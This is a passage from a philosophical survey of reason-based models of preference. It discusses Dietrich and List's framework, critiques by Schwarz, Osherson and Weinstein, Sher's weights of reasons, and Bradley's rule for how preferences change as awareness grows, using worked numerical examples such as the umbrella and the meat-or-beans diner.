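Whether the model can explain a set of choices depends on P, the set of possible reasons that the theorist allows. Dietrich and List prove that it can explain the choices exactly when they satisfy two conditions. The first is that if two options have all the same properties in a context, the agent chooses both or neither. The second adapts a standard condition from economics to combinations of properties. Each combination includes all of an option's properties in P, even those that don't motivate the agent. A combination S is *revealed weakly preferred* to T if, in some context, the agent chooses an option with S when an option with T is available. The second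 condition is that whenever S is available in a context and is revealed weakly preferred to every combination available there, the agent chooses an option with S.

If P contains only the three sizes, Sen's guest violates the second condition. He reveals a preference for {medium} over {small} when there are three slices, so the condition requires him to take the medium slice when only those two are left, but he takes the small one. If P also contains politeness, his choices satisfy both conditions, because the medium slice has a different combination of properties in each context.

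A theorist can also allow too many properties. If P contains a separate property for every option in every context, such as "being the medium slice at Tuesday's dinner", the model can explain any choices, so its explanations are worthless. Dietrich and List reply that the usual theory has the same problem. An economist who treats the medium slice on Tuesday and the medium slice on Wednesday as different options can find a preference relation to fit any behaviour. They compare such moves to the nineteenth-century astronomers who postulated a planet, Vulcan, to reconcile Mercury's orbit with Newton's theory.

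Even with a sensible P, the second condition never relates choices from contexts with different context properties, because those properties are part of each combination. If the wording of the label is a context property, the shopper could respond to a change of label in any way without violating either condition. The theorem therefore permits framing effects but doesn't predict their direction. Predicting it would require a further hypothesis, such as that a label draws attention to the property it names.

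### What choices reveal about motivation

The most natural explanation of Coco's behaviour is that size motivates him only when he smells chocolate. But his choices also fit another explanation, in which size and the presence of chocolate both motivate him all the time, and he ranks a big fruit above a small one when there is chocolate in the basket but ranks them equally when there is not. Dietrich and List prove that for any explanation in which the motivating properties vary, there is another in which they never vary and which predicts exactly the same choices.

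The result matters for their claim to explain changes in preference. Someone who sees only an agent's choices can always attribute them to a fixed concern with features of the context rather than to a change in motivation. So choices alone cannot show whether Coco has lapses of rationality or unusual but stable principles about fruit.

We can infer more from an agent's choices if we assume that only option properties motivate her. Under this assumption, Dietrich and List count a property as *revealed* to motivate her if adding it to one of two options, or removing it, changes what she chooses. The contexts compared must have the same context properties. Choosing moisturiser over sunscreen on a cloudy day, for example, is no evidence about whether protection from ultraviolet light motivates someone on a sunny one. The method also requires a wide range of contexts, including some in which the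 options differ only in the property of interest, and such contexts may not exist. In a shop that sells only expensive goods, no one can remove the property of being expensive from a single item.

Dietrich and List therefore allow other evidence, including what people say and how their brains respond to a stimulus. They suggest that people may know which properties they are considering better than they know why they are considering them. The shopper could probably report that she was thinking about fat, but might not realise that the label had prompted this. A theorist can also prefer explanations with few motivating properties, or ones in which those properties vary little between contexts, but these preferences can conflict. Coco's choices can be explained by a smaller set of properties that varies between contexts or by a larger set that stays the same.

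### Predicting choices in new contexts

If size and politeness explain the guest's choices of cake, one can predict that he will take the medium biscuit from a plate of three. A preference relation over slices of cake does not support this prediction, because it contains no information about biscuits. Dietrich and List describe three methods of prediction. Each method requires less similarity between the new context and those already observed than the previous one.

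The *cautious* method makes a prediction only if the new context offers the same combinations of properties as an observed one. If P contains the property of being a biscuit, the cautious method makes no prediction here. The *semi-courageous* method compares only the motivating properties of the options, so it predicts that he will take the medium biscuit. But it still requires the new context to have the same context properties as an observed one, so it makes no prediction if music is playing for the first time. The *courageous* method ignores any context property that has made no difference to his motivation so far.

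The cautious predictions are correct as long as the agent's choices in the new contexts also fit the model. The semi-courageous ones are correct if the particular explanation of his past choices also holds in the new contexts, and the courageous ones are correct if, in addition, no further context property affects what motivates him. This last assumption can fail. An observer who has met William only at dinners without chocolate would make the courageous prediction that he will be polite at the next one, and would be wrong if the host served chocolate.

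Two explanations that fit the same observations can also give different predictions. Suppose that when the basket has no chocolate, Coco has only chosen between small and medium fruit. If size does not motivate him in such contexts, he treats all fruit as the same, so he should also be indifferent between small and big. If size always motivates him, a big fruit without chocolate is a new combination, and none of the three methods gives a prediction.

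The weighing relation ranks whole combinations of properties, which limits what one can learn by recombining them. Suppose someone prefers cherry yoghurt to plain when both are full-fat, and low-fat to full-fat when both are plain. It doesn't follow that she will like low-fat cherry yoghurt best, because she may find that cherry yoghurt tastes thin without the fat. To predict her choice, one would also have to assume something like additive weights.

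### Moral theories as reasons structures

In *What Matters and How it Matters*, Dietrich and List (2017) show that the same framework can represent moral theories. A *normative relevance function* replaces M and picks out the properties that matter morally in each context, and the weighing relation determines how they matter. An option is permissible if its relevant properties rank at least as high as those of every other available option. Sometimes no option is permissible, for example when a theory forbids every violation of rights and all the options violate someone's rights.

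For a utilitarian, the relevant properties are amounts of total welfare, and larger amounts rank above smaller ones. A *satisficing* utilitarian requires only that an option produce at least 80 per cent as much welfare as any other available option. If three options produce 100, 85 and 70 units, the first two are permissible. Removing the best option lowers the threshold from 80 to 68, so the option worth 70 becomes permissible too. No complete and transitive ranking of the options can produce these verdicts, since it would have to rank 100 and 85 equally, and 85 and 70 equally, but 100 above 70. Dietrich and List's representation needs only one relational property to produce them, that of reaching the 80 per cent threshold.

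Dietrich and List use the two kinds of context-dependence to define some familiar distinctions in ethics. A theory is consequentialist if only option properties ever matter, provided that the description of an option includes all its consequences. It is relativist if different properties matter in different contexts, and otherwise universalist. By these definitions, satisficing utilitarianism is universalist but not consequentialist.

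Some philosophers think every plausible moral theory can be restated in consequentialist form by counting more things as consequences. Dietrich and List agree that this always works if one builds the entire context into each option, but they object that the restatement then merely lists the theory's verdicts. They also argue that two theories can agree on every verdict and still differ, because they give different reasons. Derek Parfit, for instance, argued that the best versions of consequentialism, Kantian ethics and contractualism largely agree about what to do. Jamie Dreier thinks little is at stake in such cases, but Dietrich and List think anyone who takes moral reasons seriously should disagree with him.

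The two explanations of Coco's choices raise a similar problem, but in that case a psychologist can look for evidence about what Coco notices. If two moral theories agree on every possible case, philosophers cannot use intuitions about cases to choose between them and have to argue about the reasons directly.

### Cup colours and attributes

In *Dietrich and List on reasons*, Schwarz describes the model as a version of multi-attribute utility theory in which the set of attributes can change. That theory, a standard tool of decision analysis, represents each alternative as a combination of attributes and assigns utilities to the combinations. Schwarz likes the theory and accepts this part of the model, but he points out that the changing set of attributes is unnecessary for choices that depend on the menu. Sen's example of the guest supports this point, since size and politeness motivate the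 guest throughout. Dietrich and List's own theorem shows more generally that a fixed set can reproduce any choices that a changing set can. The case for a changing set therefore rests on psychological evidence that what motivates people changes.

Schwarz mainly objects to treating the selected properties as the agent's reasons. Suppose someone prefers coffee to peppermint tea because of the taste, and the coffee comes in red cups and the tea in blue ones. A theorist could say that the colour of the cup is the only property that motivates her. This predicts the right preference, but the colour is not a reason for her. According to Schwarz, Dietrich and List give no informative account of what makes a property a selected one.

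Their definition of revealed motivation is a partial answer. One could offer her coffee in a red or a blue cup, and then coffee or tea in cups of the same colour. If she is indifferent in the first case and takes the coffee in the second, her choices reveal that the taste motivates her and the colour does not. But this only works if someone can vary the cups. It also identifies whatever affects her choices, which may not be a reason. If red cups made her more likely to choose coffee without her noticing, the test would count their colour as motivating, although she would not regard it as a reason.

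Schwarz considers a definition that Dietrich and List could adopt, on which a property is selected if and only if it is a reason for the agent's preference. This excludes the colour of the cups, but it would then be circular to explain what reasons are in terms of selected properties. He adds that it would be unclear why attention, which Dietrich and List use to explain framing, should have anything to do with which properties are selected. Defining selection as attention would avoid the circularity, but people can attend to the colour of a cup when it is not a reason for anything. The circularity is a problem for anyone who wants the model to explain what it is for something to be a reason, but not for anyone who only wants to derive preferences from reasons.

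### Can sentences solve the problem of framing?

Schwarz also argues that explaining framing effects requires properties finer than sets of alternatives. If "80% fat-free" and "20% fat" were the same property, the shopper's weighing relation would have to rank it both above and below ∅. But he adds that, with finer properties, one might know the outcome and the selected properties and still be unable to tell which of those properties the outcome has.

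Dietrich and List's 2013 theory already allows finer properties, since reasons can be sentences. In the 2016 framework, a property is an abstract object that picks out a set of option-context pairs, and two properties can pick out the same set. This is enough to explain the shopper's behaviour. Both descriptions are true of the yoghurt whichever label it has, so the outcome still determines its properties, and the label affects only which of them motivates her.

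Now suppose the shop puts two identical yoghurts side by side, one labelled "80% fat-free" and the other "20% fat", and she chooses the first. Both sentences are true of both yoghurts. The set M(K) applies to the whole context, so whichever properties it contains, she should see the two yoghurts in the same way and be indifferent. Appealing to sentences therefore answers Schwarz's point when one frame covers the whole context, but not when the frame differs between options.

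Adding the property of having a label that reads "80% fat-free", which only one of the yoghurts has, would explain her choice without fine-grained properties. But it would imply that she cares about the label itself, when it seems more likely that the label affects how she thinks about the fat. Using sentences causes another problem under uncertainty, because weak independence fails, as it did for the two descriptions of an election candidate.

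### A utility scale for each reason

In Dietrich and List's model, an option either has a property or lacks it. Osherson and Weinstein (2012), in *Preference Based on Reasons*, instead give each reason its own utility scale. In their example, someone thinking of installing a fire alarm pictures her home with an alarm but otherwise unchanged, and compares it with her home as it is now. One scale measures safety, another cost, and a third takes both into account.

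They turn this into a formal logic. The formula p ≽<sub>X</sub> q means that p is at least as good as q as far as the reasons in the set X are concerned. A *selection function* s represents the agent's imagination, so that s(w, p) is the possible world she pictures when she is in world w and supposes that p is true. If p and q are both possible, then:

p ≽<sub>X</sub> q is true in w if and only if u<sub>X</sub>(s(w, p)) ≥ u<sub>X</sub>(s(w, q))

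A single world thus represents the whole proposition, whereas Jeffrey's formula averages over all the ways the proposition could be true. Osherson and Weinstein assume that the scales already reflect probabilities, so the chance that the alarm will fail lowers its score for safety. This keeps the logic simple, but it means the logic does not separate beliefs from desires as Jeffrey's theory does.

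The logic can express different ways of combining reasons. Suppose the home scores 5 for safety with an alarm and 3 without one, and scores 1 for cost either way because the alarm is free. If the overall score is the average, the home scores 3 with the alarm and 2 without it. If the overall score is the lower of the two scores, it is 1 either way. So averaging satisfies the principle that an option is better overall if it is better on one scale and equal on the other, but taking the minimum does not.

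Even the weaker principle that an option is better overall if it is better on every scale has exceptions. Osherson and Weinstein imagine someone who enjoys the company of people who live in luxury and admires people who preach self-restraint, but does not want to have dinner with a hypocrite who does both. Dietrich and List's weighing relation can easily represent this because it ranks the combination directly. Their axioms also connect an agent's preferences across different sets of motivating properties. In the most general version of Osherson and Weinstein's logic, nothing connects the overall scale to the separate ones, so the agent's overall preferences could ignore both safety and cost. Osherson and Weinstein have to add a condition, called *locality*, that the combined score depends only on the scores for the individual reasons.

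Their language can also express reasons for having reasons. Low-powered cars are cheap, so a person could have a financial reason to want buying one to be in the interest of her safety. Dietrich and List's model cannot express this directly.

Osherson and Weinstein derive principles of preference from assumptions about the imagination. For example, suppose someone pictures a world in which "I buy a Ford or a Chevrolet" is true. Assume that if she buys a Ford in that world, she pictures the same world for "I buy a Ford", and likewise for the Chevrolet. Then if she prefers buying one or the other to buying a Toyota, she must prefer at least one of the two to the Toyota. Osherson and Weinstein also prove that a mechanical procedure can determine whether any formula of the language could be true. But the verdicts of a majority of three scales can form a cycle, like the car buyer's rankings of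 speed, size and environmental friendliness, and no single utility scale can represent a cycle. They suggest replacing the scales with more general relations to allow for cycles.

### The umbrella

All the reasons so far have been features that make one outcome better than another. Schwarz gives an example of a different kind of reason, in which someone carries an umbrella because it is raining. The rain is clearly a reason to carry it, but it doesn't make the outcome with the umbrella better, because it is raining either way. With the umbrella she is dry and warm, which counts in favour of that outcome, and her arm is in a slightly awkward position, which counts against it. Without it she is wet and cold, but her hands are free.

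Schwarz concludes that some reasons are things that ultimately matter to a person, such as being warm, while others are facts that bear on how to get what matters, such as that it is raining. In his view, Dietrich and List model only the first kind.

Their weighing function can still help to explain the effect of the rain, if one combines it with probabilities. Suppose being dry has a weight of 10 and having free hands a weight of 2. The umbrella guarantees a total of 10. Leaving it at home yields 2 if it rains and 12 if it does not. When the probability of rain is 0.1:

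V(umbrella) = 10  
V(no umbrella) = 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 12 = 11

(These values are not normalised.) She leaves the umbrella at home. If she learns that it is raining, she compares 10 with 2 and takes it. The same properties motivate her before and after, with the same weights, so the rain affects her decision only through her beliefs.

### Sher's comparative value

Sher offers a way to measure how strongly a fact like the rain supports an act. The idea, as explained by Schwarz, in *Sher on the weight of reasons*, is to ask how much learning the fact would improve the act compared with some other act. EV(A vs B) is the expected difference in value between acts A and B, and the weight of a reason R is the change that R makes to this difference:

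w(R, A vs B) = EV(A vs B | R) − EV(A vs B)

The umbrella is worth 1 less than no umbrella before she learns about the rain, and 8 more afterwards. The rain therefore has a weight of 8 − (−1) = 9.

Without the comparison with another act, the news that an agent will win the lottery would absurdly count as a reason for her to get a coffee. The news raises the expected value of getting a coffee, because getting a coffee and winning the lottery is better than just getting a coffee. But it raises the expected value of staying in the office by the same amount, so the difference between the two acts doesn't change.

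Sher's formula also determines how reasons combine. For two reasons R and S and a fixed pair of acts:

w(R and S) = w(R) + w(S | R)

Here w(S | R) is the weight that S has once R is known. If neither reason affects the weight of the other, their combined weight is the sum of their separate weights. Nair (2021), in *"Adding Up" Reasons*, quotes an example of Sher's in which this is not so. A medical treatment would prolong a patient's life by at least one year, and also by at least two. Adding the weights of these two facts would count the first year twice. The formula avoids this because, once the patient knows that she would gain at least two years, she learns nothing new from the fact that she would gain at least one, so that fact has a weight of 0. Dietrich and List's theorem for uncertain outcomes doesn't apply to such pairs of reasons, because one entails the other.

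The main difficulty is that the weight of a reason depends on how probable it already was. If the probability of rain is 0.9, carrying an umbrella is already worth 7 more than not carrying one, and learning that it is raining adds only 1. If she is already certain of the rain, the rain has no weight, although it is as good a reason as ever to carry an umbrella.

Sher replies that the relevant probabilities are *deliberative* probabilities, for which the agent sets aside what she knows, rather than her actual beliefs. Schwarz argues that since the wrongness of murder is a very strong reason against it, Sher has to say that the deliberative probability that murder is wrong is close to zero. He doesn't see why setting aside one's knowledge should leave one almost certain that murder is permissible. He objects that the probabilities are then chosen to fit our judgements about reasons, so we cannot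 use them to work out how strong a reason is or whether two reasons are independent.

Sher also considers deriving the probabilities from the weights. In the umbrella example, rain has a weight of 9 and its absence a weight of −1. Their probability-weighted average must be 0, so the probability of rain must be 0.1. According to Nair, Sher proves that if weights satisfy five conditions, one can define probabilities and utilities such that an agent who does what she has most reason to do also maximises expected utility. Schwarz considers one of these conditions implausible, namely that two incompatible reasons never have the same weight.

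Nair points out that the theorem assumes that reasons have numerical weights, and that nobody has yet derived these weights from plausible principles about which reasons are stronger. Dietrich and List do better here because they derive their weighing function from preferences among prospects, but the function covers only the things that ultimately matter to the agent.

Schwarz suggests an alternative that uses Jeffrey's theory and needs no second act for comparison:

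w(R, A) = V(A and R) − V(R) − V(A)

By Bradley's definition of conditional desirability, this equals V(A | R) − V(A), or how much more desirable the act is supposing R is true. Suppose the probability of rain is again 0.1, and the agent is equally likely to take the umbrella or leave it, whatever the weather. Then V(umbrella | rain) = 4 and V(umbrella) = −0.5, so the rain has a weight of 4.5. This is half Sher's figure because it compares taking the umbrella with the average of the two acts.

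The result still depends on how likely the rain was. Schwarz mentions that subtracting V(A | not-R) instead of V(A) might be better, and in this example that gives 4 − (−1) = 5 whatever the chance of rain. The formula would still treat an act as evidence, which causes a different problem. Suppose someone learns that smoking is pleasant and does not cause cancer, but that a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke. What she learns about the gene is no reason for her not to smoke, but the formula counts it as one because smoking would be a sign that she has the gene. Schwarz proposes replacing V with a causal measure of value, which ignores what an act is merely a sign of.

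## Whether the models explain preference change when concepts are acquired

In the examples so far, the agents already understood the properties involved. The shopper knew what fat was before she read the label on the yoghurt, and the voter who stops caring about availability still knows what it means. But some changes of preference begin when a person learns to draw a new distinction. Someone who has never thought of animals as able to suffer may come to see them that way and stop eating meat. Dietrich and List can describe this as a new property starting to motivate her. Bradley has a separate rule for agents who become aware of new possibilities.

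### Learning a fact, attending to a property, acquiring a concept

Three events could make someone stop wanting a chicken dish. She might learn a fact, for example that the chicken came from a farm with the kind of cramped cages she already objected to. She might begin to attend to a property that she had long understood. Dietrich and List give the example of a person who, after suffering from gallstones, chooses food for its healthiness and no longer for its rich taste, though he presumably knew which foods were healthy before he fell ill. Or she might acquire the concept of animal suffering, and so begin to distinguish meals that involve it from meals that do not.

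Each event changes a different part of the two models:

| Event | Dietrich and List | Bradley |
|---|---|---|
| Learning a fact | The probabilities of the alternatives | Probabilities, by some form of conditioning |
| Attending to a familiar property | The motivational state M | The desirabilities of some cells, by generalised conditioning |
| Acquiring a concept | M, or the properties that could enter M | The set of propositions about which she has attitudes |

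In his 2022 reply to critics, Bradley sorts propositions into four tiers by how available they are to a person's judgement. The innermost tier contains the propositions she is paying attention to. The second contains those on which she has a view without thinking about it, as Bradley believed there was milk in his fridge before he used it as an example. The third contains those on which she could form a view but has not, such as whether most people in Kathmandu keep milk in their fridges. The outermost contains those of which she is strictly unaware. The ancient Egyptians, for example, could not have formed an opinion about which smartphone has the longest battery life, because they could not conceive of a smartphone. Paying attention moves propositions between the inner tiers, whereas acquiring a new concept brings them in from the outermost one.

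For Dietrich and List, the effect of a new concept depends on which of their accounts of motivation one adopts. If a property motivates the agent as soon as she has the concept of it, the new concept changes M directly. If she must also attend to the property, the concept only allows the property to enter M. Dietrich and List stress that an agent can have a concept of something without judging that it matters. Their model can represent someone who understands that her dinner caused suffering and doesn't care. Either the property of causing suffering is not in M, or it is in M with a weight of 0.

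### A choice between meat and beans

Suppose someone values a meat dish at 2 and a bean dish at 1. She then acquires the concept of animal suffering, which has a weight of −3 and applies to the meat but not to the beans. If weights are additive, the meat is now worth 2 − 3 = −1 and the beans are still worth 1, so she switches to beans.

This assumes that she knows the meat involved suffering. If she gives that probability q, the meat is worth 2 − 3q, which is less than 1 only if q is above one-third. Someone who acquires the concept but believes that farm animals seldom suffer will keep eating meat until she learns more about farms. Her preference then reverses when she learns a fact, although that fact would have meant nothing to her without the concept.

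Dietrich and List's model permits the reversal, but its weighing function is the same in every motivational state, so the −3 must have been in that function all along. Her choices before she acquired the concept could not have revealed this number, because they would have been the same with a weight of 0 or +3. Her switch to beans shows only that the weight is below −1. To find its exact value, one would have to offer her gambles. If going without dinner is worth 0, for instance, a weight of −3 makes her indifferent between no dinner and an even chance of meat or beans, because 0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × 1 = 0.

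It is also unclear what it means for her to have had the weight beforehand. On the cognitivist interpretation, the weight would have to be a judgement of hers, but she could not have judged that suffering makes a meal worse without a concept of an animal's suffering. That leaves the dispositional interpretation, which Dietrich and List call the thinnest. They also say that the agent need not have direct access to her weighing relation. On this interpretation, she was already disposed before the change to rank the beans above the meat if suffering ever came to motivate her.

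This explanation is poor if the only evidence for the disposition is the switch it is supposed to explain, but better if the same disposition also accounts for other choices. Suppose that suffering has a weight of −3 wherever it occurs, and that she used to value leather shoes at 2 and canvas ones at 1. She should then switch to canvas shoes as well. But this prediction assumes that weights are additive, which does not follow from the two axioms. Without that assumption, suffering might count heavily against food and not at all against shoes.

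A theorist could also try to explain the −3 itself. Perhaps the agent has always cared about suffering in people, and on acquiring the concept she saw that animals suffer too. This would explain the new aversion by deriving it from an old one that she had already shown in other choices. But the property that motivates her would then be suffering in general, which was in M from the start. She would now recognise it in the production of meat, which is much closer to learning a fact than to acquiring a new motive. The weighing relation must include the −3 from the outset only if her aversion to animal suffering does not follow from anything else she cares about, and then the model does not explain it.

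A similar dispute has arisen about beliefs. Mahtani (2020), in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, argues that people have dispositional attitudes towards propositions they are unaware of, and that these attitudes help settle what they should believe once they become aware. Bradley replies with an example. Suppose he has never heard of quetzals but is disposed to bet at even odds on any claim about unfamiliar things whose names begin with "q". He is then disposed to bet at even odds that quetzals can fly. In his view, this does not give him a degree of belief that they can, nor does it give him a reason to adopt one when he learns that quetzals exist. Betting dispositions are evidence of belief only when the person can rationally assess the bet.

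Likewise, the diner's disposition to turn against meat on acquiring a concept is not yet an aversion to suffering, and it doesn't justify one. Dietrich and List could accept this, since they mainly want to explain preferences rather than justify them, and a disposition can be part of a causal explanation even if it is not an attitude. But they could then no longer say that the weighing relation describes how she has always weighed her reasons, at least for reasons she could not have understood.

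### Which preferences have to survive

Even if the model doesn't predict the −3, it might still predict which preferences stay the same. Under Axiom 2, a new motivating property cannot affect her preference between two alternatives that both lack it. If she preferred beans to mushrooms before, and neither dish involves suffering, she must still prefer beans.

Axiom 2 does not apply to two dishes that both involve suffering, just as it did not apply to the fish and the steak that both came with Bordeaux. She might switch from veal to mutton, for example, because tender meat now reminds her that the animal was young. The axiom also does not apply to the choice between meat and beans, because only the meat has the new property. It would be equally consistent with a new concept that made her like meat more.

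A menu of ten dishes, six of which involve suffering, has 45 pairs. Axiom 2 fixes her preferences in the 6 pairs where neither dish involves suffering, but leaves open the 15 where both do and the 24 where only one does. Adding the stronger Axiom 3, which also covers pairs that share the new property, would fix 21 of the 45.

Even for the 6 pairs, Axiom 2 applies only if suffering motivates her and its absence does not. Anyone who can tell which meals involve suffering can also tell which do not, so when she acquires the concept of a property, she also acquires the concept of its negation. If a property motivates her as soon as she has the concept of it, then suffering and its absence start to motivate her at the same time. Every dish on the menu then has one of the new properties, so Axiom 2 no longer applies to any pair.

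In the footnotes to *A reason-based theory of rational choice*, Dietrich and List come close to this version of their theory. They describe conditions under which Axiom 1 follows strictly from the idea that concepts motivate. Under these conditions, the agent sorts the alternatives into classes and doesn't distinguish between alternatives in the same class. The properties that motivate her are exactly those that can be formed by combining whole classes. If the meals that involve suffering make up one or more classes, the remaining meals make up the others. So if a property motivates her, its negation does too, and Axiom 2 rules nothing out under the conditions that guarantee Axiom 1.

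They also deprive the weighing relation of its content. Each alternative now has a motivating property on one side or the other of every distinction the agent draws, so its combination of motivating properties identifies exactly which distinctions those are. The same combination can therefore never occur in two different motivational states, and her ranking in one state places no constraint on her ranking in any other. The first theorem still holds, but the single weighing relation is just a collection of separate preference orders, which one could assemble for any agent who satisfies Axiom 1.

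The account based on attention avoids this result, because a person can focus on the suffering behind one meal without also focusing on the absence of suffering behind another. Axiom 2 then constrains preferences again, though the theorist needs evidence about what the person notices. So the model is most informative about people who attend to only some of the properties they can conceive of, and least informative if a new concept is enough by itself to motivate them.

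### Bradley's rule for growing awareness

In *Changing Your Mind*, a chapter of the published version of *Decision Theory with a Human Face*, Bradley (2017) treats *awareness growth* as a change in the domain of propositions about which the agent has attitudes. His conservative rule is that when the domain grows, the agent should keep her old beliefs and desires as her beliefs and desires conditional on the old domain.

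In his 2022 reply, Bradley illustrates the part about beliefs with a horse race. Someone thinks that only two horses can run, and after careful research she gives Speedy a probability of, say, 0.6 and Steady 0.4. Then she hears that a third horse, about which she knows nothing, is also running. If she gives the newcomer a probability of 0.25, she should give Speedy 0.45 and Steady 0.3, which keeps the ratio between them at three to two. Economists call keeping this ratio fixed *reverse Bayesianism*. Bradley derives it from a principle he calls Conservatism, that one should not revise an attitude without a reason, and from the thought that merely becoming aware of a new possibility does not change the balance of reasons between the old ones. If the number of horses affects how well each one runs, she has gained new information as well as new awareness, and he would model the two separately.

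Mahtani found a serious problem with the rule. Suppose someone thinks that the person in a house must be the landlord or the tenant, gives each a probability of one half, and then realises that it could be somebody else. The rule requires the ratio of the landlord's probability to the tenant's to stay the same, so the two remain equally likely. But "tenant" used to be equivalent to "not the landlord", so the rule also requires the ratio of "landlord" to "not the landlord" to stay the same, which keeps the landlord's probability at one half. Both requirements can hold only if the probability of somebody else is zero.

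Bradley accepts the objection and adopts a solution from the philosopher Joe Roussos. Before applying the rule, one must decide which proposition in the new domain corresponds to each proposition in the old one. In an *extension*, the new possibility lies outside all the old ones, as the unknown visitor does, and "tenant" still means the tenant. In a *refinement*, the agent divides an old possibility into several new ones, which together correspond to the old one.

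This decision determines whether the rule allows the diner's reversal. Suppose first that what she used to think of as meat corresponds only to meat produced without suffering. Meat produced with suffering is then a new possibility, so this is an extension. She must still value meat 1 point above beans on the supposition that no suffering is involved. But the rule doesn't determine how she values meat produced with suffering, so she may form a new desire that values it at −1, and choose the beans without changing any of her old desires.

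Now suppose that "meat" corresponds to both meat produced with suffering and meat produced without it. This is a refinement, and her old domain covers all of the new one, so she must still value meat at 2 and beans at 1. She may value meat produced without suffering 3 points above meat produced with it, as long as the probability-weighted average stays at 2. If she does, and thinks that 90 per cent of meat involves suffering, the values must be 1.7 with suffering and 4.7 without, since 0.9 × 1.7 + 0.1 × 4.7 = 2.

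| | Beans | Meat without suffering | Meat with suffering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dietrich and List, weight of −3 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Bradley, extension | 1 | 2 | Not determined |
| Bradley, refinement | 1 | 4.7 | 1.7 |

(As before, the values are not normalised.) In the last row, her dislike of suffering appears as a strong liking for meat produced without it, and she still prefers ordinary meat to beans. Even if she learned for certain that the dish in front of her involved suffering, she would value it at 1.7 and choose it. The information would be enough to change her choice only if she started out thinking that less than two-thirds of meat involves suffering. Otherwise her desires must change in a further step. Generalised conditioning can represent that step as a fall of 2.7 in the value of both kinds of meat, to −1 and 2, as in Dietrich and List's model.

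So under the rule, the reversal must be a separate change, in information or in desire, only if acquiring the concept is a refinement. Refinement seems the more natural description, because the dinners she used to enjoy came from animals that suffered, whether or not she could conceive of it, so her liking for meat was a liking for those dinners. But she might protest that she had never wanted meat of *that* kind, in which case acquiring the concept would be an extension. Bradley concedes that his rule still needs a fuller account of when to describe a change as a refinement and when as an extension.

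If the change is an extension, the two theories are more alike than they appear. Both preserve her preferences among the alternatives that lack the new property. Axiom 2 requires this directly, while Bradley's rule preserves her preferences on the supposition of the old domain, which here consists of those alternatives. One could therefore drop the assumption that the −3 was there all along and let the weighing relation expand as she acquires concepts. Axiom 2 would then be a rule for extending it without changing the old rankings. Dietrich and List mention in passing that forming preferences includes "taking on a weighing relation in the first place", but they do not describe how an agent does this.

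If the change is a refinement, the two theories differ on whether a new concept can itself provide a reason to change an old preference. Bradley thinks that new possibilities leave the balance of reasons unchanged. This is plausible for the race, since the mere presence of a third horse is not evidence about the other two. It is much less plausible for the diner, who now has a reason against eating meat that she lacked before. Conservatism requires her to keep an attitude only if she has no reason to revise it, so it does not by itself require her to keep valuing meat at 2.

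Bradley could answer that the revision comes after the concept is acquired. He agrees that entertaining new possibilities can prompt inquiries and inferences that change old attitudes, and he wants to model these as later steps to keep the effects of awareness separate from those of information. This answer has some support, because people sometimes grasp that meat involves suffering and go on eating it for years before they stop. Dietrich and List can explain the delay by saying that these people did not attend to the suffering at first, but not if the concept alone is supposed to motivate them. Still, Bradley's own theory does not explain the later step, because it takes the new desirabilities as given.

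Most of the debate about awareness growth concerns beliefs. In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, Steele and Stefánsson (2021) ask whether the maxim of leaving unaffected beliefs alone extends to new concepts. Bradley made his concession about later inferences in response to examples from that paper. In *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows*, Pettigrew (2022) holds that rationality constrains responses to new awareness much less than responses to new evidence. In *Dynamic Awareness*, Halpern and Piermont (2020) reject reverse Bayesianism as a general rule, because an agent's entire view may change when she becomes aware of new features.

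Economists have gone further than Bradley in holding desires fixed. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025) says that a key axiom behind reverse Bayesianism is that preferences about risk do not vary with awareness, and that work on games between partly unaware players assumes this implicitly. Suppose that before the diner acquires the concept, she values meat at 2, beans at 1 and no dinner at 0, and so is indifferent between beans and an even chance of meat or no dinner. The axiom requires her to stay indifferent after she acquires it. But once meat is worth −1 to her, the gamble is worth −0.5, and she prefers the beans. Someone who wanted to keep the axiom could say that meat she knows to involve suffering is a different outcome, which again treats the change as an extension.

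### The cost of treating every change as learning

An economist who believes in fixed tastes, as Stigler and Becker did, might deny that the diner's desires changed. As Dietrich and List describe the argument, the economist would divide the alternatives finely enough that the diner's preferences among them never change. The meat dish would then be an uncertain prospect that might or might not involve suffering, rather than a single alternative, and her change of mind would be a change in the probabilities of those outcomes.

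The numbers work only if the diner was weighing these possibilities before she had the concept. Suppose she used to give suffering a probability of one half. Meat was worth 2 to her on average and is worth −1 now that she is certain of the suffering, so meat without suffering must have been worth 5, because 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × (−1) = 2. On this account, suffering lowers the value of meat by 6 points, although her valuation fell by only 3. The reduction is closer to 3 if she thought suffering less likely, but it is exactly 3 only if she gave suffering zero probability, and then conditioning could never have made her believe in it. The economist must also say that she would gladly have swapped ordinary meat for meat certified as free of suffering when she could not yet have understood the certificate.

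Dietrich and List mainly object to the size of the set of alternatives. Every concept that the agent might one day acquire splits each alternative in two, so ten such concepts turn one dish into 1,024 alternatives and twenty turn it into more than a million. The agent would need a utility and a probability for each, which Dietrich and List find psychologically implausible. In their view, the economist keeps the theory simple by holding preferences fixed, but this makes the picture of the agent's mind far more complicated.

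Dietrich and List's own model is open to part of this complaint. A weighing relation over ten possible reasons may have to rank up to 1,024 combinations, including combinations of properties that the agent can't yet conceive of. They can answer that these rankings are dispositions, which the agent need not have in mind, but the economist could say the same about preferences among finely divided alternatives. Their model still has one clear advantage, because its agent needs no probabilities for possibilities she has never thought of. The economist's agent needs them from the start and has to revise them correctly as she learns.

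### Is the weighing relation a preference, and can it change?

Dietrich and List think it is better to keep preferences stable by distinguishing the alternatives as the theorist describes them from the alternatives as the agent perceives them. A person who can't tell a caffè latte from an Australian flat white perceives them as the same drink, so she is indifferent between them. If she learns to tell them apart, she may come to prefer one, although her preferences among drinks *as she perceives them* have not changed. Formally, each context has a perception function that assigns to every real alternative the combination of motivating properties the agent sees in it. The weighing relation is then a fixed preference relation over what she perceives.

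This description suits the acquisition of concepts better than any other in their work. Before the change, the diner perceives two plates of chicken as the same meal even if only one of the birds suffered, and afterwards she perceives them as different meals. But if the weighing relation is a preference relation, it must already rank a meal she has never perceived, so the problem about the −3 remains. Dietrich and List think that the choice between the two descriptions depends partly on the observer and may have to be settled by psychology.

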